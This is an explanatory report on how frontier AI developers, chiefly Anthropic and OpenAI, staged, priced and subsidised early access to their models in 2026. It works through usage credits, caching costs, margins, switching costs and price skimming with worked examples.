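# Subsidised Early Access, Premium Pricing and Release Decisions for Frontier AI Models

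## How frontier models are released, priced and paid for

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build such models, including Anthropic (the maker of Claude), OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Google. For several years, they mostly opened new models to all paying customers at announcement or soon after. In 2026, some of them began giving selected organisations early access first. Part of this access was free, and the companies charged high prices once the free allowance ran out. They opened the models to the public later, with added safeguards (classifiers, monitoring and refusals that block or divert dangerous requests).

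Computer security was the main stated reason for early access. A model that finds software flaws is useful to both defenders and attackers. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) cites two results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser before the public release, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that it was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion. The Mythos series, which began with that preview in April 2026, is the fullest example of the new practice. The cost of the practice, and who bears it, depends on how a developer makes money.

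### Where the revenue comes from

Businesses often use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive its answers. The developer meters this use in tokens, the units of text (often a short word or part of a longer one) that a model reads and writes. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, many of Anthropic's customers pay this way, and about 250 organisations spend $10 million or more. Individuals can instead pay a fixed monthly subscription. The fee doesn't depend on how much they use the model within the plan's limits, so the developer carries the risk of heavy use.

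Developers also sell through cloud platforms. For example, a company that already rents computing power from Amazon, Google or Microsoft can add Anthropic's Claude to the same bill. On some platforms the cloud provider runs the service and bills the customer, while on others Anthropic runs it and the provider's marketplace only collects the payment. The cloud companies have several interests in these sales because all three sell Anthropic computing power, resell its models and compete with it, and Amazon and Google have also invested in it.

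Resale through cloud partners makes revenue figures hard to compare between companies. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that when a customer spends a dollar on tokens through a cloud partner, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of roughly 20 cents. Both accounting methods are defensible, but Anthropic's produces a much larger revenue figure from a similar sale.

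### How a bill adds up

The list price of a model is its published price per million tokens, before credits, discounts and lower rates for cached text. Input tokens (what the model reads) and output tokens (what it writes) have separate prices, and output costs more because the model produces it one token at a time. Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens at the start of December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, the top model on general sale, cost $8 and $40. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model for simple tasks, cost $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens.

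Many requests repeat the same long text. For example, a model working through a large program in steps receives the earlier part of the session again at every step. The developer can store the processed text for a few minutes to avoid most of the work of processing it again, and passes part of the saving on to customers. For Opus 5.5, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the input price, and each later reading costs 0.05 times the input price.

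Take a request with 50,000 input tokens, of which 40,000 are a document that the customer will send again, and 15,000 output tokens:

| Item (Opus 5.5, price per million tokens) | No caching | First request with caching | Each later request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input, $4 | $0.20 | $0.04 | $0.04 |
| Writing to the cache, $5 | – | $0.20 | – |
| Reading from the cache, $0.20 | – | – | $0.008 |
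| Output, $20 | $0.30 | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Total | $0.50 | $0.54 | $0.348 |

With caching, the customer pays four cents more for the first request and about fifteen cents less for each later one. Most of the remaining cost is output, so caching saves little for customers who ask short questions and get long answers. The same request to Fable 5.2 without caching would cost exactly one dollar.

Anthropic also takes 50 percent off for batches of requests that can wait, adds 10 percent when the customer wants the processing done only in the United States, and doubles the Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 prices for a faster mode. Some customers negotiate discounts. Under Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a rate card in force from 31 August, a promotional price does not change the list price. This matters for usage credits, the prepaid or donated allowances that a customer spends by using a model,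 because developers state credits in dollars at list price. That is the amount the recipient would otherwise have paid. The developer gives up a different amount, which depends on its costs.

### Training, serving and margins

Anthropic's costs became public when it prepared to list its shares and filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October. A company must file an S-1 with the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), before it may sell shares to the public. The SEC does not vouch for the document's accuracy, but the Securities Act of 1933 makes the company and those who sign it liable to investors for material false statements and omissions, so its claims carry more weight than those in a press release. Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November to add third-quarter results, and the interim accounts are still unaudited, according to *Anthropic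 swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

Training a model is a fixed cost, which the developer pays before it sells any access to the model and which does not depend on the number of customers. Serving the model, known as inference, adds a cost for every request. Developers' accounts list the cost of serving paying customers under "cost of revenue" and the cost of training under research and development.

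Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of revenue:

gross margin = (revenue − cost of revenue) ÷ revenue

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates Anthropic's gross margin at about 85 percent for the first half of 2026. The margin is that high partly because Anthropic books the cut that cloud resellers take under sales and marketing, which is not deducted from gross margin. When Tom's Hardware subtracts partner fees and marketing as well, 66 cents of each dollar of revenue remain. Despite its high gross margin, Anthropic made an operating loss in that half-year. Serving customers took less than a third of its computing bill, and most of the rest went into training, research and internal use.

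The two kinds of cost combine in a simple way. If *p* is the price of a token, *c* the cost of serving it, *q* the number of tokens sold over the model's life and *F* the cost of training, then

profit from the model = (*p* − *c*) × *q* − *F*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training cost $1 billion and that serving takes 15 cents of each dollar of sales. The developer must then sell about $1.18 billion worth of tokens to recover the training cost, *F*. By the time it decides about release, it has already spent *F* and cannot get it back by waiting. The decision can affect only the revenue left after serving costs, which stays at zero until somebody pays to use the model. A model also has a limited revenue window, the months in which it earns most of its money before rivals or successors match it, so a delay may lose sales permanently.

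In practice, *c* is not as simple as in the formula. Anthropic orders much of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and pays for it as it arrives, whether or not customers use it. When demand exceeds supply, the company rents more at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more", according to the amended filing quoted by Rijo. Training, research and customer requests also share the same pool of chips, so a chip serving one group of users is unavailable for other users or research. The opportunity cost of compute is the value of the best use forgone. It is close to zero when there is spare capacity, but can far exceed the ordinary cost of serving during a shortage, which Anthropic says it faces.

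Reports about these companies often quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year, for example one month's sales multiplied by twelve. It shows the pace of sales at one moment, not the money received over a year. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's run rate at $47 billion in May 2026, although the company had recorded only $4.6 billion of revenue in all of 2025. Both figures can be right because sales were growing very fast. Run rates are not part of the standard US accounting rules, and companies define them differently. Augment, an investment site, notes in *Anthropic's S-1* that some companies annualise recent revenue and others annualise recent bookings, meaning orders that customers have placed.

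### The stages of release

In a staged release, a developer gives successively larger groups access to a model. The first group is the developer's own staff, who use the model for research and programming and test it for dangerous abilities. The developer alone decides when this internal use begins and how far it extends.

In a gated preview, the developer chooses which outside organisations may use the model. Anthropic first released Mythos Preview this way through Project Glasswing, a programme for defenders of important software, which it later extended to about 150 further organisations in more than fifteen countries. In trusted access, outsiders apply and the developer admits those who meet its criteria. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a Cyber Verification Program for security teams and a Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists. Those who pass the vetting get capabilities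 that Anthropic blocks for the public, and by default they must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring.

General availability is the stage in which any paying customer may use the model. It can follow trusted access or run alongside it. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model at the same list price, but Mythos goes to vetted organisations, while Fable is on general sale with safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. The safeguards seem to make little difference to ordinary work. In Anthropic's own measurements on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent. The company attributes the gap to tasks in which the safeguards intervened. It gives only the Mythos result for its main cybersecurity tests, so they do not show how much the safeguards reduce performance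 there.

Governments can also restrict access to models. In 2026 US export controls applied to Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations only after the government had approved it. Access could be withdrawn because the model runs on computers that Anthropic controls or supervises. If Anthropic had published the model's files, nobody could have recalled the copies that people had downloaded.

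Staged release is older than the present market. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive text. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, and looked for signs of misuse between releases. OpenAI lost no sales by waiting, since it gave the files away and did not yet sell access to its models.

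### Safety frameworks and the question of time

A safety framework is a developer's own published rules on which capabilities require which protections before training or release continues. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's the Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. In broadly the same way, each names dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help with cyberattacks, and describes a threshold for each. The developer tests new models, and if one crosses a threshold, the developer must put stronger safeguards in place or withhold the model. Some thresholds concern the development of AI itself. In its amended S-1, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet its own policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". According to Rijo, this would trigger extra safety rules. The developers have revised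 their frameworks more than once.

Landolt and colleagues argue that such frameworks determine whether a developer may deploy a model, but not when or in what order different groups should get it. A framework can lengthen a stage indirectly, because a release has to wait until the safeguards are ready, but it gives no rule for how much longer defenders should have the model to themselves after that. Two developers could follow identical frameworks, and one might keep its preview closed for a week and the other for half a year.

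That leaves the developer to decide how long a stage lasts, and the developer has a financial interest in the decision. In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a share offering that CBS News reported was a record (*Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). On the day trading began, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary over training and deploying its systems, and said the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Anthropic sets the price of the model, bears the cost of waiting and judges how dangerous the model is, so its financial interests could influence its judgement of the danger.

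## Free credits for the first users: what they cost and what they return

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving a closed group of organisations access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to cover a large part of the whole group's costs during the preview. It also donated $2.5 million to two open-source security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and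 $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

Anthropic also said at the outset that once the free usage ended, participants could continue at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, through its own API or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Partners agreed to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

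On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions no new credits for them. On 6 October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the top tier of its Cyber Verification Program, the vetting scheme for security teams. According to *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the scheme is open only to paid plans and accounts with billing set up.

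### Free usage for subscribers and at OpenAI

Ordinary subscribers also had a free period. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it included the model in paid subscriptions at no extra cost until 22 June. From 23 June, subscribers would have to buy usage credits on top of their monthly fee to use it. Anthropic attributed the limit to capacity, saying it expected demand to be very high and hard to predict.

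According to the newsletter Roo, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June because of US export controls, restored it on 1 July and then twice postponed the end of the free period. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* gives the final date as 19 July. Subscribers therefore had roughly 22 days of free use over six weeks, instead of the planned 14 days. In July they could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. Because this came out of the existing allowance, heavy users of Fable 5 had less left for other models, which reduced the extra cost to Anthropic. After the free period, Fable 5 became a standard part of the more expensive plans, while subscribers on cheaper plans had to buy usage credits for it.

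OpenAI attached smaller sums to its cyber programmes at first. Its Cybersecurity Grant Program began with $1 million and offered grants in steps of $10,000. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (5 February 2026), OpenAI committed another $10 million in API credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names the first recipients as Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits, which all work in software security.

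The sums grew a hundredfold in September. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to help organisations with few resources, such as water utilities, local governments and community banks, use its cyber models. OpenAI wants them to use the full amount within six months. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* notes that the commitment consists of credits, access and training rather than cash. Organisations have to apply, and OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that applying guarantees neither eligibility nor funding. OpenAI calls the access "subsidized", which could mean free or discounted, so the $1 billion may count all of the usage at list price or only the part that OpenAI waives.

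A week later OpenAI offered US public bodies a smaller discount for a longer period. Under its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), federal, state, local and tribal governments pay no licence fee (normally $15 per user per month) and half the usual price for usage. The agreement runs for 27 months from 1 October 2026.

### What $100 million in credits costs

The figures below are calculated from published terms and accounts, and Anthropic has not released its own. The $100 million in credits, split evenly, would be $2 million for each of the about 50 initial organisations, or $500,000 each if the 150 later organisations are included.

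The number of tokens that the credits buy depends on the mix of input and output. At four input tokens for each output token, the average price is

(4 × $25 + 1 × $125) ÷ 5 = $45 per million tokens

At that price, $100 million buys about 2.2 trillion tokens, or 44 billion for each of the first 50 organisations. A team that scans a large program may have the model read much more than it writes. With 20 input tokens per output token, the average price falls to about $30 per million tokens, and the credits buy about 3.4 trillion tokens. Discounts for cached text would increase that total.

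Anthropic had serving costs of $2.38 billion and revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. That is 14.6 cents of serving cost per dollar of revenue, or a gross margin of about 85 percent. If the same ratio held for Mythos Preview and partners used all their credits, the credits cost Anthropic itself about $14.6 million. For comparison, Tom's Hardware estimates that all free access to Claude used at most $640 million of computing in the same half-year.

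This assumes the chips would otherwise have stood idle. During the shortage Anthropic reports, the real cost of free credits is the revenue a paying customer would have brought in on the same chips.

Mythos Preview may also have needed more computing per dollar of list price than Anthropic's average product. Anthropic has not published a margin for it, so the table shows how much this would matter.

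| Arithmetic for $100 million of credits, all used | Spare chips: serving cost | Scarce chips: revenue forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview costs as much to serve, per dollar of list price, as Anthropic's average sale | $14.6 million | $100 million |
| It costs twice as much to serve | $29.2 million | $200 million |

The credits can therefore cost more or less than their face value. In the bottom right-hand cell, they cost twice their face value because the same chips could have earned $200 million from average customers. The cost also depends on who gets the credits. If a partner would have paid the list price anyway, Anthropic loses a dollar of revenue for each dollar of credit, even if it has spare chips.

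The same reasoning applies to discounts. If OpenAI's serving costs resemble Anthropic's (OpenAI has not published comparable accounts), government usage at half price would bring in 50 cents for every 15 cents of serving cost. OpenAI would earn less per token than it does from other customers, but it would not sell at a loss.

### When a free period pays for itself

Penetration pricing means selling below cost, or giving a product away, to win customers who will pay enough later. A model with two periods shows when this works. In the first period, the developer loses an amount *L* on each customer that it serves for free. In the second, the customer wants *q* tokens. A rival offers an equally good model at a price of *r* per token. Moving to the rival costs the customer a one-off sum *S*, the switching cost, which might consist of staff time for rewriting and retesting software. If the developer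 now charges *p*, the customer stays as long as

*p* × *q* ≤ *r* × *q* + *S*

The highest price that keeps the customer is *r* + *S*/*q*. If each token costs the developer *c* to serve, its second-period profit at that price is (*r* − *c*) × *q* + *S*. Some recipients of free usage will leave, and others would have bought the model without it. Let *a* be the share that became customers because of the free period, and *d* the present value of a dollar earned in the second period. The free period pays if

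*a* × *d* × [(*r* − *c*) × *q* + *S*] > *L*

Strong price competition pushes *r* down towards *c*, so only the switching cost can repay the loss. If customers can also switch at no cost, no free period pays for itself in this way.

On Anthropic's figures, a $2 million credit costs the company about $0.29 million when chips are idle. Suppose the credit wins one recipient in four and the second period is close enough to ignore the discount *d*. Each customer won must then bring in about $1.2 million of profit. At Anthropic's average margin over serving cost, that takes about $1.4 million of later spending, even with no switching cost. Many customers spend roughly that much. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that more than 1,900 each generated at least $1 million of revenue in the year to September 2026. If chips are scarce and the credit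 costs its full $2 million, each customer won must spend about $9.4 million. Hindustan Times counts only about 250 organisations that spend $10 million or more.

If chips are still scarce in the second period, the case for free credits weakens further. The developer can already sell everything it can produce, so a new customer only replaces another who would have paid about the same. The true cost of serving a token is then close to its price, so the term (*r* − *c*) × *q* shrinks towards zero and the developer gains little from attracting more buyers.

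Penetration pricing makes more sense if the developer expects its capacity to outgrow demand. Anthropic has reason to plan for that because it has signed up for roughly $800 billion of further computing capacity, by Tom's Hardware's estimate. Some of those contracts are conditional. Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that these commitments could squeeze its margins if customer demand slows. On this view, a customer won in 2026 is worth having because, if it stays, it may use chips that arrive in 2027 or 2028.

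On 9 June, after the preview, Anthropic let its Glasswing partners move to Mythos 5 at $10 and $50 per million tokens, less than half the earlier price. Anthropic would have had less reason to cut the price if its partners had been locked in, though falling costs could also explain the cut.

### How easily customers switch

A business that uses a model through an API can often switch to another developer's model with small changes to its software. Some cloud platforms make this easier by offering several developers' models on one bill. Most of the effort usually goes into testing, because instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another.

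Several facts suggest that customers can bear this cost. According to Anthropic's filing, as quoted in OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1: Finance Takeaways* (2026), models released in the six months to 30 September brought in over 80 percent of third-quarter revenue. Customers thus moved most of their spending to new models within months, which normally requires some retesting. But most presumably kept the same account and tools, so this is better evidence that they can easily change models than that they can easily change developers.

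Some large customers already deal with more than one developer. Nine days after Glasswing launched, OpenAI named the organisations that had joined its own trusted-access programme. They included five of Glasswing's eleven launch partners: Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Once a company has accounts and approvals with both developers, it can move work between them at little extra cost, so free credits from one developer can't lock it in for long.

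Many of Anthropic's customers also have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*. Five customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing even one could hurt. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), one executive, Matt Rogers of the technology company Mill, calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Axios also cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April, which suggests that market positions were still changing.

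Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from all subscriptions when its free period ended, but it kept the model in the more expensive ones and gave users of the cheaper ones a one-time $100 credit. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, argues that competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the original plan untenable, since few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without the company's best model. Roo attributes the decision to capacity, saying that Anthropic kept Fable 5 where the monthly fee covered the cost of the computing. Both explanations fit the outcome. If Willison is right, subscribers were so ready to leave that Anthropic could not start charging extra after the free period, as penetration pricing requires.

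The main figure on the other side is Anthropic's net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which The Indian Express also reports. This means that a group of customers that spent $100 a year earlier now spends about $900, even after subtracting those who left or cut back. It shows that customers who try Claude tend to use much more of it, but not that they would find it hard to leave, because AI spending grew quickly in general and a customer can spend more with two developers at once.

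Switching costs may still grow. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* treats them as something Anthropic has yet to create, by embedding itself in how its customers work. Cybersecurity offers two ways to do this. First, vetting takes time, and a team that Anthropic has approved must apply again to use OpenAI's restricted models. Second, both developers are building their models into other companies' security products. A hospital that buys such a product does not choose the model inside it, so the decision to switch models falls to the product's maker, which would have to rebuild and retest the product.

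### Trial, feedback and reference customers

Free usage can be profitable even when customers can easily switch providers, because buyers can judge the quality of some products only by using them. Economists call these products experience goods. A security team, for example, cannot tell from a published test score how many real flaws a model will find in the team's software, or how many false alarms it will raise.

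Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company sees a one-in-three chance that a model is worth $3 million a year to it, and otherwise expects no benefit. Before trying the model, the company would pay at most $1 million for it, so it refuses a price of $2 million. After a free trial, one in three such companies learns that the model is worth $3 million and buys it for $2 million. If serving costs are 15 cents per dollar of revenue, the developer earns $1.7 million from each buyer, or about $570,000 per trial. This covers the $290,000 cost of serving each trial, even without lock-in.

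This argument does not easily explain the size of the Glasswing credits. An API has no large entry fee, and $1,000 would have bought about 22 million tokens of Mythos Preview at the mix used above. A company like Apple or Google could easily have paid to test the model on part of its software, but it could not buy access without an invitation. As a way to try the model, the invitation was therefore probably worth more to the large partners than the credits were. A trial also helps rivals once they have similar models, because a company that has learned how useful such a model can be may test theirs too. The argument fits Fable 5 better, because many individuals would hesitate to pay by the token for a model they had never used, and the free period let them try it within a plan they already had.

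Early users also report faults. Anthropic said in June that it would improve its safeguards after launch so that they blocked fewer harmless requests, and it needs examples of real work to do this. It keeps customer data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which also helps it find such errors, though it promised not to train new models on the data. OpenAI expected its trusted-access participants to help it learn from real use and improve its safety systems. The developer keeps what it has learned even if the customer later switches to another provider. But it learns less from the thousandth scan of one program than from the first scan of a different one, which is a reason to give small credits to many organisations rather than large credits to a few.

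Early users can also serve as references. The April announcement listed some of the best-known companies in technology and finance. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the payments company Stripe had used the model to change a 50-million-line program in one day, work that would have taken a team more than two months. Such reports can persuade buyers who have no other way to judge quality, although Anthropic chose which ones to publish.

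These references have limited value. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and resell its models, so their participation is weaker evidence of quality than an independent customer's would be. The five partners that also joined OpenAI's programme lent their names to both companies. The later members offered Anthropic hardly any publicity, because it declined to name the organisations it added in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). If Anthropic had chosen them mainly for publicity, it would presumably have named those that were willing.

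### The case for subsidy without a commercial return

Benefits that neither the developer nor the recipient captures can also justify a subsidy. Open-source software is the clearest example. Anyone may use it for free, and companies that build products on it usually pay its maintainers nothing. When the maintainers fix a flaw, all users of the software become safer, including those who did not contribute.

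A flaw is worth fixing if the total benefit to users is greater than the cost of finding and fixing it, but the maintainers have a financial reason to fix it only if their own gain is greater than that cost. For example, a fix that costs $20,000 and saves 10,000 companies $50 each has a total benefit of $500,000. Yet no single company will spend $20,000 to save $50, and each does best to wait for someone else to pay. A subsidy from a developer, a government or the users acting together covers the difference between the cost and the maintainers' gain.

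Both developers make a version of this argument. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) notes that volunteers or nonprofit foundations often maintain widely used programs and may lack the means to defend them. The company set up a fund with $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source projects. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) calls open-source software "shared infrastructure" and offers maintainers free subscriptions and API credits. The argument extends to a water utility, even though its software is not shared in this way, because the people who depend on the water would bear much of the harm from an attack.

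The argument is weaker for most of Glasswing's launch partners. Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase sell products and services that depend on their own security, so they gain a great deal from finding flaws in their software. Their customers gain too. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the organisations it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But a subsidy changes what a company does only if the company would not otherwise have paid, and these companies could afford $2 million. The argument fits the Linux Foundation and the smaller open-source organisations better. Anthropic's announcement did not break down the $100 million between them and the large companies. Its later fund for open-source projects and OpenAI's $1 billion commitment go more directly to recipients who could not have paid.

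Credits may also be the wrong kind of help. By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck had become checking, disclosing and fixing them. That work takes people as well as tokens, and a maintainer who receives more reports but has no more time may be worse off. In Patch the Planet, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits therefore checked each finding before it reached a maintainer and helped to write the fixes. Such work costs the funder far more per dollar of stated value than credits do. If the chips would otherwise have been idle and serving costs were average, all $100 million of Anthropic's credits cost it less than four times as much as its $4 million in donations.

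## Why the price starts high and then falls

Glasswing partners who had used up their credits had to pay the list price, which in April was five times the price of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. By November, the newest model of the same class cost about a third as much. The table compares list prices per million tokens with those of Opus, the tier Anthropic recommends for most everyday work.

| Date (2026) | Model | Input | Output | Opus model on sale that day | Multiple of the Opus price |
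|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | $25 | $125 | Opus 4.6: $5 / $25 | 5 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | $10 | $50 | Opus 4.8: $5 / $25 | 2 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | $10 | $50 | Opus 5: $5 / $25 | 2 |
| 3 September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | Opus 5: $5 / $25 | 2 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | $8 | $40 | Opus 5.5: $4 / $20 | 2 |
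| 17 November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | Opus 5.5: $4 / $20 | 2 |

Anthropic cut the price by 60 percent in June and by 20 percent in November. After June, its top models cost twice as much as Opus, except for seven weeks in the autumn when Opus had become cheaper but Fable had not. OpenAI charged the same as Anthropic for its own top model in September, and again in November, eight days after Anthropic's cut.

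### A 45 percent cut with an unchanged list price

The table shows no price cut in September, yet Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 & Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported a cut of "up to 45%" in its headline. According to overfeed.news' *Anthropic adds three Claude Mythos models to OpenRouter* (2026), a 5 December listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many developers, still priced Mythos 5.1 at $10 and $50.

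Both are correct. Anthropic left the input and output prices alone and cut only the price of cache reads, from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens. Take a long programming session in which the model reads 6 million tokens from the cache, writes 200,000 tokens to it and produces 30,000 tokens of output:

| Item | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cache reads, 6 million tokens | $6.00 | $1.50 |
| Cache writes, 200,000 tokens at $12.50 per million | $2.50 | $2.50 |
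| Output, 30,000 tokens at $50 per million | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Total | $10.00 | $5.50 |

The customer saves 45 percent because cache reads made up 60 percent of the old bill. Free Press Journal puts the saving for typical work at about 25 percent, which implies that cache reads made up a third of the old bill.

The same confusion arose in November. In *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, Forlini (2026) reported that version 5.2 was 80 percent cheaper than GPT-6 Astra for cached tokens ($0.20 versus $1), but only 20 percent cheaper for ordinary input and output.

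### Serving cost

The simplest explanation for the April price is that Mythos Preview was expensive to run. Anthropic hasn't published the model's size or serving cost, so the figures here are one outsider's estimate, based on its likely size and the hardware available in spring 2026.

Large models usually send each token through only some of their parameters, called the active ones. The computation needed to read input depends on the number of active parameters. The cost of writing output depends more on the total number, because the chips must hold the whole model in memory and fetch parts of it for every token. Total size matters a lot on smaller systems but hardly at all when enough chips are closely linked.

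The outsider assumed that Mythos Preview had about 10 trillion parameters, roughly three times as many as an earlier Opus model. On the largest linked systems, it might cost twice as much per token to serve as Opus. Few of those systems were available in the spring, and on smaller ones the cost might double again. Mythos Preview would then cost four times as much to serve as Opus, while its price was five times as high. If Anthropic wanted the same margin on both models, serving cost would explain about $100 of the $125 output price.

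A separate calculation covers the cost of reading input. Suppose that the model has 1 trillion active parameters:

- Each active parameter takes about two arithmetic operations per token, so a million tokens take 2 × 10¹⁸ operations.
- A current Nvidia chip performs about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at best, and perhaps 60 percent of that in practice, so the job takes about 11 minutes.
- At $3.50 per chip-hour, this costs $0.65.

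Doubling the result to allow for a 50 percent margin, and doubling it again because fast responses use chips less efficiently, gives $2.60, compared with a list price of $25. Serving cost may therefore explain why Mythos Preview cost so much more than Opus, but it does not explain why either model's price is so high.

Fable 5 may be larger than Anthropic's earlier public models. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent company that tests AI models, found that Fable 5 answered unusually many factual questions correctly. Among models whose size is public, larger ones tend to do better on this test.

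The estimate also included a forecast that the cost would fall to about twice that of Opus by the end of 2026, as larger systems arrived. Anthropic's price fell to about twice the Opus price in nine weeks. Either Mythos 5 was cheaper to run than the preview, or part of the April price had little to do with serving cost.

### Scarcity

Ben Thompson argues instead, in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, that once a company has bought AI chips, it will run them all the time, since electricity costs little compared with the chips. The cost of one more request therefore hardly affects the company's decisions, which depend on the opportunity cost of using the chips for one customer instead of another.

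Thompson's example is Microsoft, whose cloud business, Azure, grew more slowly than investors had hoped. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said Azure would have grown by more than 40 percent if it had received all the AI chips that came online in the previous two quarters. Microsoft had given some of them to its own products and researchers. Those products earn higher margins, so Microsoft accepted lower cloud sales.

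The same reasoning can apply to the price of a model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rack of 72 chips costs $250 an hour and can produce either 100 million output tokens of Opus or 25 million of Mythos Preview in that time. At $25 per million, customers will buy all the Opus tokens Anthropic can supply.

| One rack for one hour | Tokens produced | Price per million | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
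| Opus | 100 million | $25 | $2,500 |
| Mythos Preview, April price | 25 million | $125 | $3,125 |
| Mythos Preview at the June price | 25 million | $50 | $1,250 |

The chips cost $10 for every million tokens of Mythos Preview. But Anthropic loses money by serving it at any price below $100, because the same rack would earn $2,500 from Opus. In general, the lowest price worth charging is

lowest price = price of the other model × (tokens per hour of the other model ÷ tokens per hour of this one)

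If Opus customers did not need the rack, even $20 would be better than leaving it idle.

Scarcity fits the April price well. It also gives a reason to charge partners who hold free credits, since people waste what is free and a high list price limits how much computing their credits can buy. It fits the June cut less well, because Anthropic was still so short of capacity that it limited subscribers' use of Fable 5. In the example, a price of $50 makes sense only if the rack can produce at least 50 million tokens an hour, half as many as with Opus. Anthropic's subscriptions suggest a similar ratio, because Fable 5 used up a subscriber's allowance twice as fast as Opus.

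### Willingness to pay

A seller can also start high because some buyers will pay more than others. In price skimming, the seller first charges what the most eager buyers will pay, then lowers the price to reach everyone else. Suppose 100 buyers would pay up to $125 for a million tokens and 900 would pay up to $50. Each wants a million tokens, which cost $10 to serve. If the seller charges $50 from the start, it earns $40 from each of the 1,000 buyers, or $40,000. If it charges $125 first and $50 later, it earns $11,500 from the eager buyers and $36,000 from the others, or $47,500 in all.

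Skimming works only if eager buyers do not wait for the lower price. Security teams have a good reason to buy early, because an attacker may find a flaw while they wait. When capacity is short, the seller also loses very little revenue by skimming, since it could not have served the other 900 buyers anyway.

Thompson noted that Anthropic had limited Mythos to companies able and willing to pay a lot. He added that a narrow release protects future prices, because rivals can train cheaper models on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Distillation requires access to the stronger model.

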